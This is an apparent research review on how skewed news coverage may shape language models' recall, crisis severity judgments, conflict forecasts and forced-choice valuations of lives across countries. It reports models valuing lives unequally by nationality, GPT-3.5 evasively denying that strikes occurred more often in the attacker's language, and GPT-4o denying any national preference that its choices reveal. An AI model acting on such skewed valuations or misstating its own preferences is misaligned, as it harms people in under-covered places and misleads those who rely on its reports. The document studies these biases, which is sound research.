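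*Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) covers 1.36 billion articles that Common Crawl gathered from August 2016 to April 2026. US outlets published 22.2% of them, German outlets 5.5%, Italian outlets 4.5% and Indian outlets 3.9%. India supplied fewer articles than Italy, although it has more than 20 times as many people. There were about 1,850 articles in English for each one in Somali. Common Crawl found these articles through web feeds, so outlets without feeds are missing.

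These figures record the publisher's country, not the country in the story, so an Italian report on Sudan counts as Italian. Studies of image captions come closer because they count the places the text mentions, although captions aren't news. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) reports that English captions in large training sets overrepresent the US, the UK and Canada and underrepresent African and South American countries, while Japan comes first in Japanese captions. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) ranks the US first in four collections but Iceland first in another, probably because of repeated content, so a country's rank can be an artifact of how the data was gathered. Counting the training articles about each crisis would settle the matter, and this should now be feasible because Lazzaroni and colleagues built an index that finds any phrase in their archive in under a second.

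### From frequency to recall

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) compares how many training documents mention each of 110 cultures with how many of that culture's foods and clothes a model has memorized. The rank correlation was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. The model had memorized at least one food for 97 of the cultures and at least one item of clothing for 45.

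The paper's explanation is that models forget during training. A model retains a fact if the fact reappears before the model has forgotten it, and a rare fact may not reappear in time. Developers usually shuffle their documents, so articles from a single week end up spread throughout training. A model should therefore remember a crisis that was in the news for only a month about as well as one that got the same number of articles over five years.

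That result concerns culture rather than crises, and it is a correlation, so something else about well-documented cultures could make them easier to learn. Other results suggest a similar link, though. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from Chinese state-coordinated news. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. News wording has evidently reached these models, although their training text is secret. In *TiEBe* (2025), a test of recall for notable events, accuracy rises with a country's GDP but hardly at all with its population.

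Recall probably improves less and less as a fact appears more often in the training data. Even the Democratic Republic of the Congo got over 500 articles a year in Dragomir's sample, which gives a large model plenty of chances to learn that the country is at war, even if its training data contains far more about Gaza. Chad got about 22 a year, so uneven coverage should do the most damage to a model's knowledge of places like Chad, and of smaller events everywhere.

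### From recall to judged importance

People tend to judge things as more common or more serious when examples come easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A language model might do something similar, but the way it learns doesn't make this inevitable.

An experiment by Waight and colleagues is the best evidence that news can change a model's evaluations, not only its facts. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on state-scripted Chinese news, another on other state-controlled news covering the same topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. Each version then went through standard post-training in English. All three became more favourable to the Chinese government, and scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model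 gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change.

This shows that a fairly small amount of slanted news can tilt a model's opinions. The slant was in what the articles said, though, while coverage skew is in how many articles there are. The same design would work for testing whether coverage skew affects a model's judgments of severity. A researcher could add 6,000 articles about one flood and 60 about another that killed as many people, state the death toll in every article, and ask the model how serious each flood was.

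Dodge and colleagues found an earlier hint that models pick up the tone of their training text. A question-answering model tended to link the word "Jewish" with good traits and "Arab" with bad ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% of those near "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera's, so the associations a model learns may depend on which outlets its developers include in the training data.

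The closest evidence on crises goes against the idea that models simply inherit the skew in the news. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) used the number of English-language articles per recorded conflict event as a proxy for the amount of training text, and found that it varied 224-fold across 22 countries. Llama-3.3-70B predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the under-covered countries. Although predicting violence isn't the same as considering it important, a model that underrated these conflicts because of thin coverage should have made the opposite error and predicted calm.

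### A storm in Bangladesh and a storm in Italy

Fetzer and Garg estimate that German coverage rises by about the same percentage for 100 storm deaths in Bangladesh as for 43 in Italy. A worked example based on this estimate shows why the direction of the error is hard to guess.

A hypothetical learner sees only how many articles German papers print. It learns from Italian storms how many deaths a given rise in coverage indicates, and it applies that scale everywhere. It would put the toll in Bangladesh at 43, less than half the true number, even if it allowed for Bangladesh's lower usual coverage. If it counted only extra articles, its estimate would be far lower. A learner that saw only Indian papers would make the opposite error and equate 100 deaths in Italy with 45 in Bangladesh.

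A model trained on articles that report "at least 100 dead" learns the correct toll, whether there are five articles or five thousand.

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the words in each article, including the death toll, not to count articles. When the toll is in the prompt, or the model saw it often enough to remember it, there is no obvious reason for the amount of coverage to affect the model's judgment. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* that models' ratings of places by infant mortality closely tracked the real figures, with a rank correlation of up to 0.85, so models clearly learn a good deal about harm in places that the press neglects.

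But when someone asks for the worst storms of the decade without supplying a list, the model is most likely to produce the names that most often followed similar phrases in training. It may leave out the Bangladeshi storm even if it can give its toll correctly when asked.

If the model never learned the toll, it has to estimate it from text about storms in Bangladesh generally, and that estimate can be too high. Suppose that storms in both Italy and Bangladesh kill 20, 60 or 100 people, equally often, and that German papers report a storm only if it kills at least 43 people in Italy or 100 in Bangladesh. They would report the Italian storms that kill 60 or 100, an average of 80, but only the Bangladeshi storms that kill 100. The true average in both countries is 60, so a model that learned accurately from every report would overestimate the toll of a typical storm in both, and by more in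 Bangladesh. Something like this might explain Llama's predictions of escalation, though Nemkova didn't test it.

A model with web search can look up a crisis's toll when it answers, but it also takes on the slant of the sources it finds. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models a country's state media to consult on territorial disputes, and the models' answers moved towards that country's claims.

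### Text that works against the skew

Encyclopedias probably offset the skew in the news more than any other pretraining source. An article on a flood normally gives its date and death toll whether or not the flood was a top news story, and quality filters increase the share of such text. But volunteers who write about a recent flood rely heavily on press reports, so a flood that reporters missed may have a very short article or none.

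Aid agencies publish figures on need in the crises that newspapers skip. In Wettig and colleagues' breakdown, these reports fall mostly under organizations' own news, a category that also includes company press releases and makes up 3.4% of the text. Filtering cuts that share to 2.6% or 0.6%, depending on the filter. A filter that discards press releases may well discard a situation report from South Sudan too, even though it isn't designed to remove aid agencies' reports.

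Some commentary also addresses the skew itself, such as The Wire's and Our World in Data's comparisons of deaths with news coverage, and CARE's yearly list of under-reported crises. A model that trains on this material learns that low coverage doesn't mean low severity. It could also learn the opposite error, that any crisis people call "forgotten" must be among the worst.

Text in local languages can describe a crisis from close by, but there is often little of it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one multilingual collection has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, which tens of millions of people speak. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit in which South American data made up, on average, less than 0.2% of text, speech and video datasets.

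The available local-language text may also come from the government. Li and colleagues searched large training collections for state media, which they define as outlets that a government owns, runs or strongly influences, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. State media supplied less than 1% of English pages but 17.8% of Uyghur, 7.0% of Hausa and 6.5% of Amharic pages. Nearly all the Hausa state media pages came from editorially independent broadcasters, while 44% of the Amharic ones came from outlets under state control. The state-controlled category now includes Voice of America, so that 44% may not all be Ethiopian government output. But Ethiopia's government fought in the Tigray war and had reason to play down civilian deaths, so more Amharic text wouldn't necessarily give a model a truer picture of that war.

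The mix is also changing. Among English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the latest jump occurred because independent outlets blocked web crawlers. Lazzaroni and colleagues found that total news volume fell from 2023, perhaps for the same reason. Newer open collections may therefore contain less of the independent press and a larger share of government output, although a company can avoid this by licensing newspaper archives.

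### Whether post-training undoes it

Waight and colleagues found that the slant from Chinese news survived ordinary post-training in their experiment. They also found signs of a similar slant in commercial chatbots, which go through far more post-training. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language, the chatbots' answers were more favorable to the government in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is a correlation, and other differences between the languages could contribute to it. The experiment's post-training was not designed to remove the slant, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a slant would survive training designed to treat countries fairly.

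In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) cite research suggesting that post-training mostly changes style and leaves a model's underlying values in place. But they found that Mistral, Qwen and Claude models leaned towards the Global South on matters of taste, such as which country has cooler people. Text that favours rich countries wouldn't produce that lean on its own. Post-training is an obvious possible cause, but Trhlik and colleagues didn't test the models without it.

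Efforts at fairness can overcorrect. In 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after users publicized historically inaccurate images. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, and it did so even in historical scenes where that was inaccurate. A chatbot that has learned not to slight poorer countries might likewise favour them when two cases are equally severe.

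### What each hypothesis predicts

Under simple inheritance, the skew in the news carries over into the model's judgments. Under correction, other training text and post-training cancel the skew, and under overcorrection they reverse it. The predictions of all three depend on the type of test.

| Test | Simple inheritance | Correction | Overcorrection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the toll of a crisis from memory | Less accurate, and too low, where coverage was thin | About equally accurate everywhere | Too high for poorer countries |
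| Naming the worst current crises | Heavily covered crises come first | The order follows severity | Neglected crises come first, even if less severe |
| Rating a matched pair | Lower score for the less-covered country | Same score | Higher score for the less-covered or poorer country |
| Forced choice with equal stakes | Favours the heavily covered country | No steady tilt | Favours the less-covered or poorer country |

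A tilt towards poorer people counts as overcorrection only if the test compares people with equal need. If the poorer people are worse off, the same tilt is justified under the priority view, which gives more weight to helping people who are worse off.

It also matters whether a model's errors follow coverage or wealth. Most tests don't separate the two, because poor countries usually get less coverage. Gaza and Chad are both poor, but in Dragomir's count Gaza got nearly a thousand times as many articles a day as Chad. If a model has inherited the skew in the news, it should rank Gaza above Chad when the facts are equally bad. A model that had only learned to favour poor places would probably rank them about the same.

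Researchers could tell which stage of training produced a skew by asking a model the same questions before and after post-training. But developers rarely release the pre-post-training versions of their strongest models, so outside researchers who test commercial chatbots usually have to infer the cause from the pattern of answers.

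## Tests of what models know and predict about different countries

Tests provide fairly good evidence that models know less about Africa and much of Asia than about Europe and North America, and this is still true of models from 2026. This gap would be expected if models simply inherited the skew in the news, but they would then also underestimate deaths and wars in places that get little coverage. Their errors are often overestimates instead, and some results that look like neglect depend heavily on how the test was designed.

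### Rating 2,000 places

In 2024, Manvi and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B, on 2,000 populated locations around the world. For each location, they prompted the models with its coordinates, its address and a list of nearby places, and asked for a rating from 0.0 to 9.9 relative to everywhere else people live.

On topics with a known answer, the models ranked places well. GPT-4 Turbo's most likely ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with real infant mortality and 0.76 with population density. For Llama 2 70B, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.55. The remaining errors clustered by region. Models ranked places in Africa and India too low on population density, even though they could give their populations when asked. They also ranked South and Southeast Asia too low on infant mortality, which is close to the error expected from skewed coverage.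 Manvi and colleagues did not consider these errors severe.

The models then rated the residents of each place for likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. The ratings rose with infant survival, a rough measure of living standards, with correlations of up to 0.70. An unbiased model would give the same rating everywhere, answer at random or refuse. Most of the lowest-rated places were in Africa, parts of the Middle East and South Asia.

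A correlation alone can make a trivial difference look serious, because ratings of 5.00 and 5.01 put two towns in the same order as ratings of 2 and 9. Manvi and colleagues therefore multiplied the correlation by the average distance of the ratings from their mean and by the square of the share of questions the model answered. Averaged over the five topics, this bias score ranged from 0.09 for Llama 2 70B to 0.54 for Gemini Pro. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.10, partly because it gave nearly the same morality rating everywhere. But when the researchers averaged over all the ratings it might have given, weighted by probability, the correlation between its morality ratings and infant survival rose from 0.10 to 0.55. The model still ranked poorer places lower, but by amounts too small to show in its normal answers.

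*Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, November 2026) tested six newer "decision models" on the same 2,000 locations. These models return a probability for each possible label instead of writing text. Companies use them to grade and route incoming material, so they are closer to a triage system than a chatbot is. With the full prompt, five of the six ranked places by infant mortality better than any model had in 2024, with correlations from 0.88 to 0.93. All six still gave poorer places lower ratings on all five personal qualities. Three had worse bias scores for intelligence than Gemini Pro had in 2024.

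GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI, was the exception in both respects. It rated almost every place about 5.0 for intelligence, attractiveness and morality, and it refused 8.8% of the intelligence questions. The small differences in its intelligence ratings still correlated with infant mortality. Its correlation for infant mortality itself was only 0.71, the lowest of the six. One possible reason is that training a model not to judge places also makes it less likely to use the ends of the scale when the differences are real, but Wongso and colleagues didn't test this.

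They compared the open models with the ordinary language models that developers had built them from, and found that most of the bias was already present in the ordinary models. At least one of the ordinary models, Gemma, had gone through post-training, so the comparison doesn't show which stage of training is responsible.

Whether a model refuses to compare countries depends heavily on the topic. Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), in *The silicon gaze*, made GPT-4o-mini choose between pairs of places more than 20 million times, on 311 questions such as which country is safer. It was most likely to refuse, or to change its answer when the order of the countries changed, on questions about stupidity, ugliness and other personal traits. It rarely did either on questions about safety, corruption or political stability. When asked where people are smarter, it put rich countries at the top and Chad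 last. Kerche and colleagues suspect that post-training discourages insults to people but not judgments about whole societies. Questions about crises mostly involve judgments about whole societies.

A model could reproduce a negative stereotype about a country's residents and still identify a drought there as severe, so the infant mortality ratings are more relevant to crises than the character ratings. The mortality ratings show that models can rank places by a real harm, and that newer models mostly do it better.

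### Recalling particular facts

A model can correctly rate infant mortality in Chad as high and still answer few questions correctly about any particular event there. Tests of specific facts show clearer gaps between regions.

The link between recall and national income in *TiEBe* holds even for events from before every model's training ended, and recall also rises with schooling and human development. The test's 23,000 questions come from Wikipedia pages that list each year's events in a region. Regions where those pages are missing or too short are left out, so the test excludes the places that models are most likely to know little about.

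*ListQA* (2026), which tests models on listing facts from Wikipedia, found that models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian content. They did well on South America, often better than on any other region outside the United States, so national income can't fully explain the differences. However, 78% of the questions concern North America, and the South American sample is small. Kerche and colleagues cite a 2024 test, WorldBench, in which models were least accurate on countries with weak economies, especially in sub-Saharan Africa.

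Newer models also track everyday norms less closely in African societies than in Western ones. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' estimates of different norms correlated with the real values at 0.86 to 0.91 within Western societies and 0.76 to 0.79 within African societies. The African correlations are still high, and GPT-5.4's average error was almost the same size in both regions (0.93 and 0.94), but it was worse at telling which norms within an African society were stronger than others.

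Regional labels can mislead in these tests. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) asked models to reconstruct travel routes and reported differences of up to 50% between Africa and North America. It counts Southeast Asia as part of the Global North, which few other studies do. GPT-4.1 did unusually well in South Asia, but most of the routes there were hiking trails in Bhutan.

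These results consistently show that models are less accurate about poorer and less documented places, but they show little about the direction of the errors. A model that gets the death toll of a flood in Niger wrong might understate it, or might overstate it by giving the toll of a worse flood somewhere else.

### Airstrike deaths in two languages

*How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (Steinert and Kazenwadel, 2025) shows how sparse coverage can raise or lower a model's estimate of deaths. The study used 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinian targets and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish ones from the Uppsala conflict database. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the attacker, date and place of each strike and asked how many people the strike killed. They asked each question 50 times in each side's language (Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli strikes, Turkish and Kurdish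 for the Turkish ones).

The estimates were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (±11 percentage points) and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish (±12 points; the preprint had reported 27%). The researchers divided each difference by the average of the two estimates, which gives a slightly larger figure than an ordinary percentage decrease. If the Arabic estimate for a strike were 100 deaths, a 34% difference on their measure would make the Hebrew estimate 71, or 29% lower.

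That figure leaves out evasive answers, in which the model denied that the strike had happened or described something else. These were more common in the attacker's language. GPT-3.5 answered that it knew of no such event 50 times in Hebrew and 52 times in Turkish, but only seven times in Arabic and never in Kurdish. Counting evasive answers as zero deaths raises the average gap to more than 50%. Many answers in Turkish to questions about Turkish strikes on Kurds instead described 13 Turkish captives whom Kurdish militants had killed in a cave.

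When GPT-3.5 gave a death toll for an Israeli strike, its Hebrew answers were lower than its Arabic ones, but both were too high on average. Steinert and Kazenwadel looked up Arabic news reports from the days after each strike and found that the tolls matched the Uppsala database. GPT-3.5's estimates in both languages were significantly higher than the reported tolls.

The researchers think GPT-3.5 couldn't match a particular strike to its death toll. It seems to have substituted the toll of a better-known attack, or a running total for the whole war. Famous attacks usually kill more people, so the substituted figures were too high. Arabic text probably contains more about deadly Israeli strikes, which would make the figures higher still in Arabic. Turkish text often had no figure to substitute. The researchers found a death toll in Turkish news for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes, and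 the news reported one death where the database listed five. A model could therefore overstate the toll of an event that got moderate coverage and omit an event that got almost none.

The researchers ran a smaller check on GPT-4 with ten strikes from each conflict. The gap was in the same direction, though GPT-4 gave fewer exact numbers. This suggests that the problem persisted after GPT-3.5, but the sample is too small to measure the size of the gap. Both models are now very old. The researchers also chose conflicts in which the two sides speak different languages because they thought such a gap was most likely there.

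*GPSBench* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.1, and found that they still often assumed an ambiguous place name meant the best-known place. When a question mentioned Rye, a town in Australia, models took it to be the English town.

Language seems to matter less for broad judgments about countries. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models favoured and disfavoured similar parts of the world in English, Russian and Chinese prompts, although other researchers have seen urgency ratings change with the language. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told where the user lived, it mentioned the user's country in 4 to 16% of answers to questions that had nothing to do with place. Models did not do this significantly more or less often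 for countries with a higher GDP.

### Underrating the freest press

*The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the reverse of what we would expect if models were simply biased against poor countries and so hardest on their institutions. It compared press freedom scores for 180 countries from six models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, with the expert index that Reporters Without Borders publishes. All six scored most countries below the experts, from 71% of countries for DeepSeek to 97% for ChatGPT. (The abstract gives 93% as the highest figure, but the results section gives 97%.) ChatGPT's scores averaged about 17 points below the experts' on a 100-point scale.

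The shortfall was greatest in countries with the freest press, most of which are rich. Loaiza and colleagues think this is because reporters in free countries publicize threats to press freedom, while authoritarian governments suppress such stories. A model's training data would then contain more complaints about the freer countries. The model would be inheriting a skew from the news, but one that makes well-covered countries look worse.

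Part of the pattern could reflect uncertainty, because any rater who is unsure and avoids extreme scores will compress the differences between countries. Across the six models, the shortfall grew by about a quarter of a point for each extra point in the experts' score, so two countries that the experts put 40 points apart would be only about 30 points apart in the models' scores. In the extreme case, a model that had no information and scored every country 40 would underrate a country that deserves 90 by 50 points, and overrate one that deserves 20. Compression doesn't explain why the scores were too low overall, so the researchers' account may still be partly right. They tested only one index and didn't vary the wording of the prompts systematically.

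Five of the six models also scored their developers' home country better than their other scores would predict. DeepSeek's score for China was nearly 20 points above the expert score.

In the entity audit, models also judged countries differently depending on the topic. They rated rich Western countries as credible and resilient, but on questions about breaking international law, they judged militarily powerful states most harshly, whether Western or not. In both studies, the direction of the bias seems to depend on what people usually write about a country in connection with the topic, not simply on whether the country is rich.

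### Predicting escalation in 22 countries

Nemkova ran the test that links news coverage to predictions about war most directly. The study measures coverage with a ratio:

attention ratio = average English-language news articles per month ÷ average recorded conflict events per month

The articles come from GDELT, a database that indexes online news, and the events from ACLED. Both averages cover the 74 months from January 2020 to February 2026. The 224-fold gap is between Myanmar, which had the lowest ratio at 0.29 articles per event, and Israel, which had the highest at 63.9. Nemkova sorted the 22 countries into three groups by ratio. Seven countries, including Myanmar, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had a ratio of 2 or less, eleven were between 2 and 10, and four (Israel, Iran, Belarus and Poland) were above 10.

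Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o received the name of a country and a 30-day period, and had to answer whether deaths in that country's conflict would rise more than 30% above their recent level. The test used the last 30 months for each country, 660 cases in total, and deaths rose by that much in 132 of them.

Nemkova compared the models with two simpler forecasters: one that always answers yes, and a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, trained on 968 earlier cases. The regression's inputs were eleven figures about recent violence and did not identify the country.

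The scores are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that proved right) and recall (the share of real escalations that got an alarm). F1 runs from 0 to 1, and a forecaster that catches no escalations gets 0.

| Forecaster | What it received | Little-covered countries | Middle group | Much-covered countries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | Nothing | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
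| Regression | Eleven figures on recent violence | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Country and dates | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | Country and dates | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | The same, plus three monthly event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o | The same, plus three monthly event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

Llama answered yes in all 210 cases from the little-covered countries, so it matched the always-yes forecaster there. GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases from the much-covered countries and missed the five escalations among them. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting conflicts, and that people in under-covered wars get a different and worse kind of AI.

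### What the forecasts can and can't tell us

Nemkova's first conclusion is probably right, but the test was almost certain to support it. Both models' training data ends in late 2023, before nearly all the test months. Prompts about Congo in March 2025 and July 2025 differed only in the date, and neither contained any information about which month would be worse. A sensible forecaster with only those prompts and that training data would give the same answer for both months.

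Whether that answer should be yes or no depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Deaths rose above the threshold in about 25% of the little-covered cases, so always answering yes was wrong about three times out of four. Doing so makes sense only if missing an escalation is at least three times as bad as a false alarm. An aid agency might well think it is, but a forecaster trying only to be right as often as possible would answer no in all 22 countries. Asking for a probability would have been more informative. A model might give 25% for Congo and 1% for Poland, which would be useful information about both countries that a yes-or-no answer leaves out.

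The comparison with the regression is less fair than it looks because the language models had less information, although Nemkova writes that they had everything the regression had. The regression used the number of recent deaths, whether deaths had sped up in the last 14 days, and the two-week baseline. The baseline helps a lot because the test defines escalation as a rise above the recent level, and it takes far fewer deaths to exceed a low baseline than a high one. The regression was also trained on hundreds of past cases with known outcomes.

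The language models' scores fell when the second prompt added some data. This is the more worrying result, especially for GPT-4o, whose alarms in the little-covered countries became less accurate than random ones. But the prompt added only three months of ACLED event counts, which include protests, with no death counts and no baseline. In the little-covered countries, the share of Llama's alarms that were right rose from 25% to 30%, but its F1 fell because it caught fewer escalations. In Myanmar, the least-covered country, both models improved sharply with the extra data, though there were only three escalations.

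GPT-4o's F1 score of zero in the much-covered countries is based on only five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel. Half the cases came from Poland and Belarus, which had no escalations and hardly any armed conflict in the test period. GPT-4o answered "no" every time and was right in 115 of 120 cases. If it had correctly predicted one escalation and raised no false alarms, its F1 would have been 0.33. A conference abstract of the same study, *Invisible Conflicts*, reports less extreme figures, with recall of 92% in little-covered countries and 23% in much-covered ones.

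The country-by-country results show that Llama predicted escalation every month in Ukraine, Israel, Palestine, Sudan, Haiti and Mali, as well as in neglected wars. Israel has the study's highest attention ratio, the number of articles per conflict event. Ukraine had the most articles of any country, about 1.1 million, and is in the middle group only because it also had the most conflict events. The total amount of text should matter more in training than the number of articles per event, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much text about a war a model was trained on. Llama's answers fit fairly well with a simpler rule of predicting escalation in places known for war or serious violence, whether or not the press covered them heavily.

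In the little-covered countries, the models raised false alarms more often than they missed real escalations. GPT-4o raised 145 alarms for 53 real escalations, and Llama raised 210. False alarms can do harm, since an agency that gets one every month will learn to ignore them. GPT-4o also missed all 11 escalations in Ethiopia and six of the seven in Somalia.

Nemkova acknowledges that the study can't show that news coverage caused any of this. The excess alarm could come from the same kind of selection that might lead a model to overestimate the toll of a typical storm in Bangladesh. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes this selection as reporting bias, in which text contains too many unusual events and too few normal ones. Foreign reporters rarely write about a quiet month in eastern Congo, for example.

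A second study, *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026), gave models much more information. It supplied conflict statistics, economic indicators and the forecasts of two statistical models for 310 cases in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. Llama's F1 for predicting escalation was 0.278, below the 0.347 it would have scored by always answering yes. It did best in Somalia (0.427) and much worse in Ukraine (0.167), so Ukraine's greater coverage didn't bring better forecasts. It predicted none of the escalations in Myanmar.

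Nemkova and Indukuri suggest that Llama's existing beliefs about Myanmar interfered with its use of the evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which Llama predicted escalation there every month, because a belief that the war is always getting worse should lead to false alarms rather than missed escalations.

The researchers then had Llama identify the kind of uncertainty it faced, such as conflicting sources, and follow an instruction written for that kind. Its overall score rose to 0.379, and its scores in Myanmar and Ukraine rose to 0.353 and 0.500. Assigning the kind at random also seemed to help, raising the overall score to 0.338. A low score for a country is therefore weak evidence about what the model learned from the news, because a change of procedure can move that score by a third of the scale.

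Both studies used only Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, which date from 2024. An agency building a warning system now would use a much stronger model and let it search for recent reports. Neither study shows how well such a system would perform in Myanmar or Congo.

### Much-reported causes of death

Causes of death are a cleaner test of whether heavy reporting inflates a model's estimates, because many countries have good statistics on them. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that people overestimate memorable dangers such as plane crashes and homicides (*CogBias*, 2026). A language model that had learned the same bias from the news would overestimate deaths from terrorism and underestimate deaths from diarrhoea.

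Nobody seems to have published this test for language models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for the availability heuristic, but does so by putting a recent example of an outcome into the prompt and checking whether the model then rates that outcome as more likely. This measures how easily a prompt influences the model, and the result would not depend on what the newspapers in the model's training data had covered.

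A direct test would be to ask models, without search, for yearly deaths from 20 or 30 causes in many countries, and check whether the errors correlate with the amount of news about each cause. Models have probably memorized the best-known national tables, so the questions would need to include provinces and years that few people write about. The answers would show whether a model overstates malaria deaths in a poorly covered province, as Llama overstated escalation in Congo, or leaves most of them out.

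## Forced-choice experiments: whose lives and needs models put first

When large language models can help only one of two people, they tend to pick the one from the poorer country. A model that had simply inherited the skew in news coverage would favor the person from the richer country. Several groups have found this tendency but disagree about its strength. Critics doubt that a forced choice measures a preference, since the model must pick someone even when it has no reason to favor either person.

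### From thousands of choices to an exchange rate

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected many choices made by language models and worked out which values would best explain them, roughly as economists measure what shoppers value.

Each question describes two outcomes, such as saving 10 people in one country or 10 in another, and the model may answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders because some models favour whichever comes first. They could then measure the share of answers favouring each outcome.

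They then assign every outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. Models don't answer consistently, so the researchers let each utility vary around an average μ with a spread σ. The chance that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% when the two averages are equal and approaches 100% as the gap grows. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that best reproduce all the choices.

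The next step is to find how utility grows with the number of people. For each country, the researchers fit the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives, a is the slope and b is the utility of a single life. Because the curve is logarithmic, each doubling adds the same amount, so going from 1 life to 2 counts as much as going from 100 to 200. They leave out any group whose utilities don't fit the curve closely. The exchange rate comes from comparing two curves and finding the numbers of lives that have equal utility.

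In an example with invented numbers, a model can save 10 people in Country A or 10 in Country B, and it picks Country B in 16 of 20 answers. If every outcome has a spread of 0.5, that 80% share corresponds to a utility gap of about 0.6. Choices between different numbers of people give a slope of 0.5 for both countries.

| Lives saved | Utility in Country A | Utility in Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
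| 10 | 1.55 | 2.15 |
| 33 | 2.15 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 2.70 | 3.30 |

Ten lives in Country B have the same utility as 33 in Country A, so the exchange rate is about 3.3 lives in A for one in B.

The slope matters as much as the gap. Suppose the model still picks Country B 80% of the time when the numbers are equal, but the slope is 0.2 because the number of people saved affects its choices less. The exchange rate then rises from 3.3 to 20. That figure would describe the model's choices correctly, since it would choose to save one person in B as often as 20 in A. But a reader who saw only the 20 would probably imagine an intense preference for people in Country B, when the number of people saved has little effect on the model's choices.

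### GPT-4o's ranking of lives

Using this method, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It treated roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. They note that the same model may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly.

In *Frontier LLM Race/Sex Exchange Rates*, the blogger Arctotherium gives the study's full order, from most to least valued lives: Nigerians, Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans. Arctotherium puts the value of one Nigerian life at about 20 American lives.

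This is almost exactly the order of income per head, from poorest to richest, but the sizes of the gaps don't follow income. If both ratios are right, one Nigerian life counted for about two Japanese lives, and one Japanese life for ten American ones. Yet Japan's income per head is well over ten times Nigeria's, while America's is only two to three times Japan's. A model that weighted lives by national poverty would put the bigger gap between Nigeria and Japan. Something else must be lowering the American figure, and the study doesn't identify it.

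Mazeika and colleagues suspect that these preferences come from pretraining data, because the values of larger models from different developers resemble each other more than those of smaller models do. But they tested chat models, which had already gone through post-training, so they can't tell whether pretraining or post-training is responsible.

GPT-4o's utilities for a general set of outcomes stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions inside long software logs. The researchers took this as evidence that the model has a coherent system of values.

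The 20-to-one figure also reached a political audience through an article for the website Pirate Wires. In it, Arctotherium (2025) worried that American military analysts who consulted GPT-4o might put Pakistani lives ahead of American ones. That would happen only if the preference carried over from bare questions about lives to military planning, which the experiment didn't test.

### Who KillBench found models spare

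White Circle's *KillBench* (2026) is a larger experiment with newer models. The company published the results on its own website in April, along with its code and data. The experiment tested 15 models from nine providers in more than 1.35 million runs, using 20 hypothetical life-and-death scenarios and six languages. Each scenario involved four people who were identical except for one attribute, such as nationality, religion or the brand of phone they owned. The model had to pick one person to save in some scenarios and one to harm in others.

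If the attribute made no difference, a model would pick each person 25% of the time, which White Circle treats as the fair rate. A nationality that the model picked 30% of the time would score 1.2 times that rate. White Circle acknowledges that a model could also be fair by refusing to choose or by drawing lots. It used 25% because it is easy to measure and because models that did choose usually described their choice as random.

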